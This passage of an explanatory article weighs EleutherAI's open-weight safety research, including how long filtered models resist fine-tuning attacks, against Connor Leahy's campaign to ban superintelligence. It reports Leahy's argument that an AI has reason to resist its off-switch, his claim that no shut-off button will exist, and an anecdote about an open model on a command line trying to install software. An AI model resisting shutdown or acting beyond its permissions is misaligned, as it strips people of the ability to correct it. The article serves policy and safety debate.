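Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier methods withstood, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues admitted that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They hoped instead that attackers would struggle to find good text to train on. The makers of the biology test had spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and text about real weapons might be harder to assemble. EleutherAI therefore claims "resistance" and not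 "robustness", and hopes that this will be enough against people who are short of data. It might not be enough against a well-funded group with its own experts.

The failure when the answer is in the prompt also matters because models can now search the web for what they don't know. The researchers replied that someone with a search tool could find the same information without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable model can also explain the information and help someone use it.

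Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but other teams found that it did not reliably prevent toxic or harmful behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer networks is to defending them. The models in the study were also small and had not been trained as chatbots.

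Other researchers have taken the method seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising for open models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but still treats the safety of open models as an unsolved problem. Its experiments removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. The models became worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This is encouraging for filtering at a larger scale, though results from protein models may not carry over to language models.

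EleutherAI now runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The institute published the models and code from *Deep Ignorance*, but as a precaution O'Brien and colleagues did not release their dataset of filtered text, an exception to the institute's usual openness.

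## Leahy's later campaign and where it conflicts with EleutherAI

While EleutherAI looked for ways to make open-weight models safer, Leahy campaigned to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Gabriel Alfour, his co-founder at Conjecture, made the bluntest demand to restrict open models, while Leahy's own remarks are vaguer. Leahy and EleutherAI probably disagree very little about the small research models it publishes, and much more about what the law should forbid.

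### From the pause letter to ControlAI

In March 2023, the month he formally stepped down at EleutherAI, Leahy signed an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before the letter came out. Because the letter asked labs to stop training, a company could not have complied by keeping its weights private. The pause would have barely affected EleutherAI, since even its largest Pythia model was far weaker than GPT-4.

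Leahy was more direct about open models that June in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The host asked why people couldn't just turn off a dangerous AI. Leahy used to answer that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop you from reaching its off button. By 2023 he answered more simply that people wouldn't try. He said companies' share prices depended on deploying AI everywhere, and hobbyists around the world were running open-source systems on their own hardware, so "there will be no shut-off button".

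He was especially worried about AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a plan and picks an action, such as a web search. The program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next action. Leahy said he had worried about this kind of system for years and had mostly kept quiet. He didn't think the existing version was very dangerous, but he expected the world to end through something like it. He also recalled that long before ChatGPT, someone came to "our Discord server", presumably EleutherAI's, after connecting a downloaded open model to a computer's command line, where it was trying to install software.

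In 2022 Leahy defended open release by arguing that a few dangerous people would do most of the harm and that nobody could keep the technology from them. In the 2023 interview he described people on Twitter who were trying to use AI to kill as many people as possible, and said that no safety plan could rely on such people not existing. He drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the existence of similar people, most likely because he had different models in mind. GPT-3 could write spam, but he expected later systems to act in the world by themselves.

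In 2024 Leahy, Alfour and colleagues published *The Compendium*, a long argument that AI threatens humanity with extinction. In their summary they blame a race between companies whose leaders think that whoever builds the technology first will gain extreme power, and they do not mention open weights. They describe progress as "bottlenecked by resources, not insights", which is in tension with Conjecture's old policy of guarding ideas above all. If resources are the bottleneck, releasing weights for free helps recipients more than sharing a clever method, because the weights contain the results of computing that most recipients could never afford.

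The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from about August 2026, that recipients can use an open model but still can't build the next one. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed anyone with the algorithms could run a leading lab. Now that progress depends on computing power, he finds open models less frightening.

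Leahy and Alfour testified to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 1 December 2025. In his opening statement, Leahy compared a ban on superintelligence to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which rival powers agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer (*Evidence*, 2025). He asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, prevent anyone from building it there and negotiate an international ban. The ban would also restrict precursors, such as AI that improves itself.

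Open models came up during the questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. One MP pointed out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not confined by borders. Leahy replied that uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are easy to spot, and that data centres offer regulators some of the same advantages. But he said the open-sourcing of many AI systems presented "novel difficulties", and that a superintelligence would probably be "a computer file that can probably never be deleted".

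Another MP asked how governments could restrict precursors. Alfour recommended several measures, including limits on open-sourcing models, because "once they're there, you cannot take them back". Leahy may well agree, but he said only that open-sourcing makes AI harder to control.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which Alfour had helped found. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a third-party digest of his statements, Leahy said Conjecture had ended after changing its product. He had once thought a company would last longer than a nonprofit, but the institute has outlived Conjecture, and he now works for a nonprofit.

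A month later, Leahy introduced himself to Canadian senators as a former head of EleutherAI and passed no judgement on the group (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, *Evidence*, 2026). His fullest defence of its releases dates from 2022 and 2023. He could consistently want a ban on superintelligence and still think it was right to publish GPT-J, so his campaign is not evidence that he now regrets the releases.

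### Which models anyone may release

Leahy's 2022 rule against releasing anything beyond the state of the art allowed more powerful releases as the state of the art advanced, whereas a ban on superintelligence would set a fixed limit regardless of what other systems exist. This contrast is inferred from Leahy's statements, and neither he nor the institute has argued it.

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones and that this gap has been stable for several years, but he gives no data for this.

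Some evidence supports a figure in that range. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, on Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In coding sessions, Ball found it "pretty much on par with the best public models of Q1 2026", which would put it three and a half to six and a half months behind. Dellinger also reports benchmark results that put Kimi K3 level with the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would mean almost no lag. But these comparisons are with public models, and Kimi K3 would be further behind any stronger models that companies held privately.

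Publishing Kimi K3 in July 2026 was acceptable under the relative rule because closed models at least as good already existed. The same rule would have forbidden publishing it in 2022, when it would have been far beyond any existing model, even though the model itself would have been no more dangerous then.

The relative rule gives its strangest result for superintelligence. Once a company had built one in private, anybody could publish another that was no more capable. Leahy told the Senate committee in April 2026 that experts widely expected the first superintelligence within two to five years, or between April 2028 and April 2031. By that forecast, if open models stayed six months behind, somebody would have one to publish between October 2028 and October 2031. The delay would come only from the companies' lead, because the rule doesn't require anyone to wait.

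Leahy's early position also included an absolute limit, though a very distant one, in his 2021 refusal to release a model with a quadrillion parameters. His early relative rule is compatible with his later position as long as somebody enforces a ban on superintelligence. The frontier would then stop short of superintelligence, and the relative rule could never permit its release. Without a ban, the rule offers no protection against the outcome he fears most.

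Alexander treats the lag as a safety margin. If companies had learned to control their own models, they would have six months to warn everyone about a dangerous open one and prepare for it. Leahy would probably trust this margin less, since he told the House committee that people might not recognise the first superintelligence until it was too late. Alexander also expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its intentions and wants people to prepare well in advance. He is relaxed mainly about crime committed with open models, which he expects governments to crack down on after the first serious incident.

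Alfour told the House committee that superintelligence gets easier to build over time, so more and more things count as precursors. A limit on precursors would therefore keep tightening while the relative limit loosened, and the first could begin to forbid a model just as the second began to allow it. Alfour gave no threshold. EleutherAI's models have at most 20 billion parameters and would presumably be allowed under such a rule for some time, but by his reasoning the threshold ought to keep falling.

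Alfour was less consistent about current models. He said that if something went wrong with a system short of superintelligence, "we can put the genie back in the bottle". A few minutes later, he called for limits on open-sourcing and acknowledged that this isn't true of open models.

EleutherAI's work on filtering training data suggests a different test, based on what a model knows. An old model with extensive information about pathogens might then be worse to publish than a newer, stronger one without it. This is a sensible way to think about misuse, but it would do little to reassure Leahy, because an AI better than any human at science could presumably work out much of what its makers had left out of the training data.

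### Who should decide, and by what law

At EleutherAI and Conjecture, the people who built a model or found a method had a large say in whether to publish it. Leahy now wants governments to decide before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. "It should be illegal to attempt to build superintelligence," he told the Senate committee, adding that only law enforcement and the military could enforce this. He wanted regulation to follow the example of nuclear power, where designers must convince a regulator that a reactor is safe before building it. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to make such a case for superintelligence.

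The institute also wants to take decisions away from the big companies, but it puts more trust in outside researchers. Biderman wanted the US government to force companies to open their systems to testing, and opposed requiring a licence to fine-tune open models. For the EU, EleutherAI and its partners proposed checks when someone puts a system into service or on the market. That would be much too late for Leahy for superintelligence, but it might suit him for today's models, since he told MPs that he enjoyed many current AI products and didn't want to halt all AI.

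The institute still relies on its own judgement about what to publish. Its researchers held back the filtered text from *Deep Ignorance*, though no law required them to. Leahy praised such restraint when he ran EleutherAI, but he no longer seems to think it is enough for the most powerful systems.

Biderman and Leahy both doubt that governments can control software once people have it. Biderman took this as a reason for governments to leave alone anyone who fine-tunes open models. Leahy told MPs that export controls on software had either failed or been very hard to enforce, and concluded that governments must step in earlier, while companies are still building the system. His argument is a good one for models that need a vast data centre to train, but it doesn't help with models that people have already downloaded.

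Leahy and EleutherAI could disagree more sharply over liability. Leahy told the House committee that when AI causes harm, the law should lean towards holding developers or employers responsible rather than users. He argued that liability should fall on whoever in the supply chain is best able to prevent the harm, which he took to be huge corporations with the best engineers. EleutherAI is tiny by comparison and can't monitor or withdraw a model after publishing it. Leahy didn't say whether his principle would spare the institute, because it can do so little about misuse, or hold it responsible, because publication was the last point at which anyone could easily have prevented the harm. Under the stricter reading, few small groups could afford the liability for publishing anything powerful. That would conflict with the protection EleutherAI sought in its EU paper for people who merely post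 open components.

Leahy's campaign is fairly typical of AI safety groups in treating open weights as a side issue. Astral Codex Ten describes most of these groups as quietly neutral. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they regard this as collateral damage. A ban on superintelligence is a policy of this kind, whereas Alfour's call to limit open-sourcing targets open release directly.

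### Loss of control and concentration of power

Like EleutherAI, Leahy worries about a future in which a few companies control AI. He told the Senate committee that big technology companies behaved like rogue states and that "their goals are power and control, not just money". But he worries more about humans losing control of AI. He thinks it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence, because the builder won't be able to control it.

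The institute's remedy is to spread knowledge of the technology and access to it. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, describes the case for them as one about ownership. In this argument, users can own an open model but can use a closed one only on its maker's terms, and if AI becomes central to the economy, that could determine whether they are independent or serfs.

Leahy told senators that he expected the threat to come from millions or billions of AIs competing for resources and for political and military control, not from one machine. If he is right, giving everyone a very powerful model would bring the danger closer. He doesn't think keeping the model inside one company would solve the problem either, so he wants nobody to build it. His disagreement with EleutherAI therefore depends heavily on whether people can keep control of such systems at all. If they can, who owns the systems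 matters a great deal, and EleutherAI's worry becomes the more urgent one.

A ban would also concentrate power, this time in governments. Leahy wants countries to verify each other's compliance, impose sanctions on those that refuse and, if necessary, respond as they would to weapons of mass destruction. This would need intrusive inspections, which governments could abuse. Leahy does pay attention to the balance of power between states. He opposes slowing data centre construction because he thinks the industry would move outside the West.

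Openness has its own weakness as a check on companies, because companies make the strongest open models. EleutherAI's models are far too small to compete with the companies' best, and Moonshot could stop publishing its weights at any time. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, backed open weights in a public letter in the summer of 2026, so support for them no longer comes only from outsiders opposed to big business.

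Leahy's views are closest to EleutherAI's on interpretability. He told both Canadian committees that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had put researchers' understanding of their models at perhaps 3%, and that he, Leahy, thought this was somewhat too high. He had guessed on Clearer Thinking that the world's best physicists could solve the problem in about ten years if they worked on it instead of string theory. As he argued in 2021, open weights let people outside the AI companies do this research. A small model like Pythia is useful for it and falls far below the limits he now wants.

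The agreement could weaken as models grow, because researchers will keep wanting the weights of larger ones. Biderman's proposal to make companies give outsiders access to their base models might satisfy both sides, since researchers could study the strongest models without anyone irreversibly releasing the weights.
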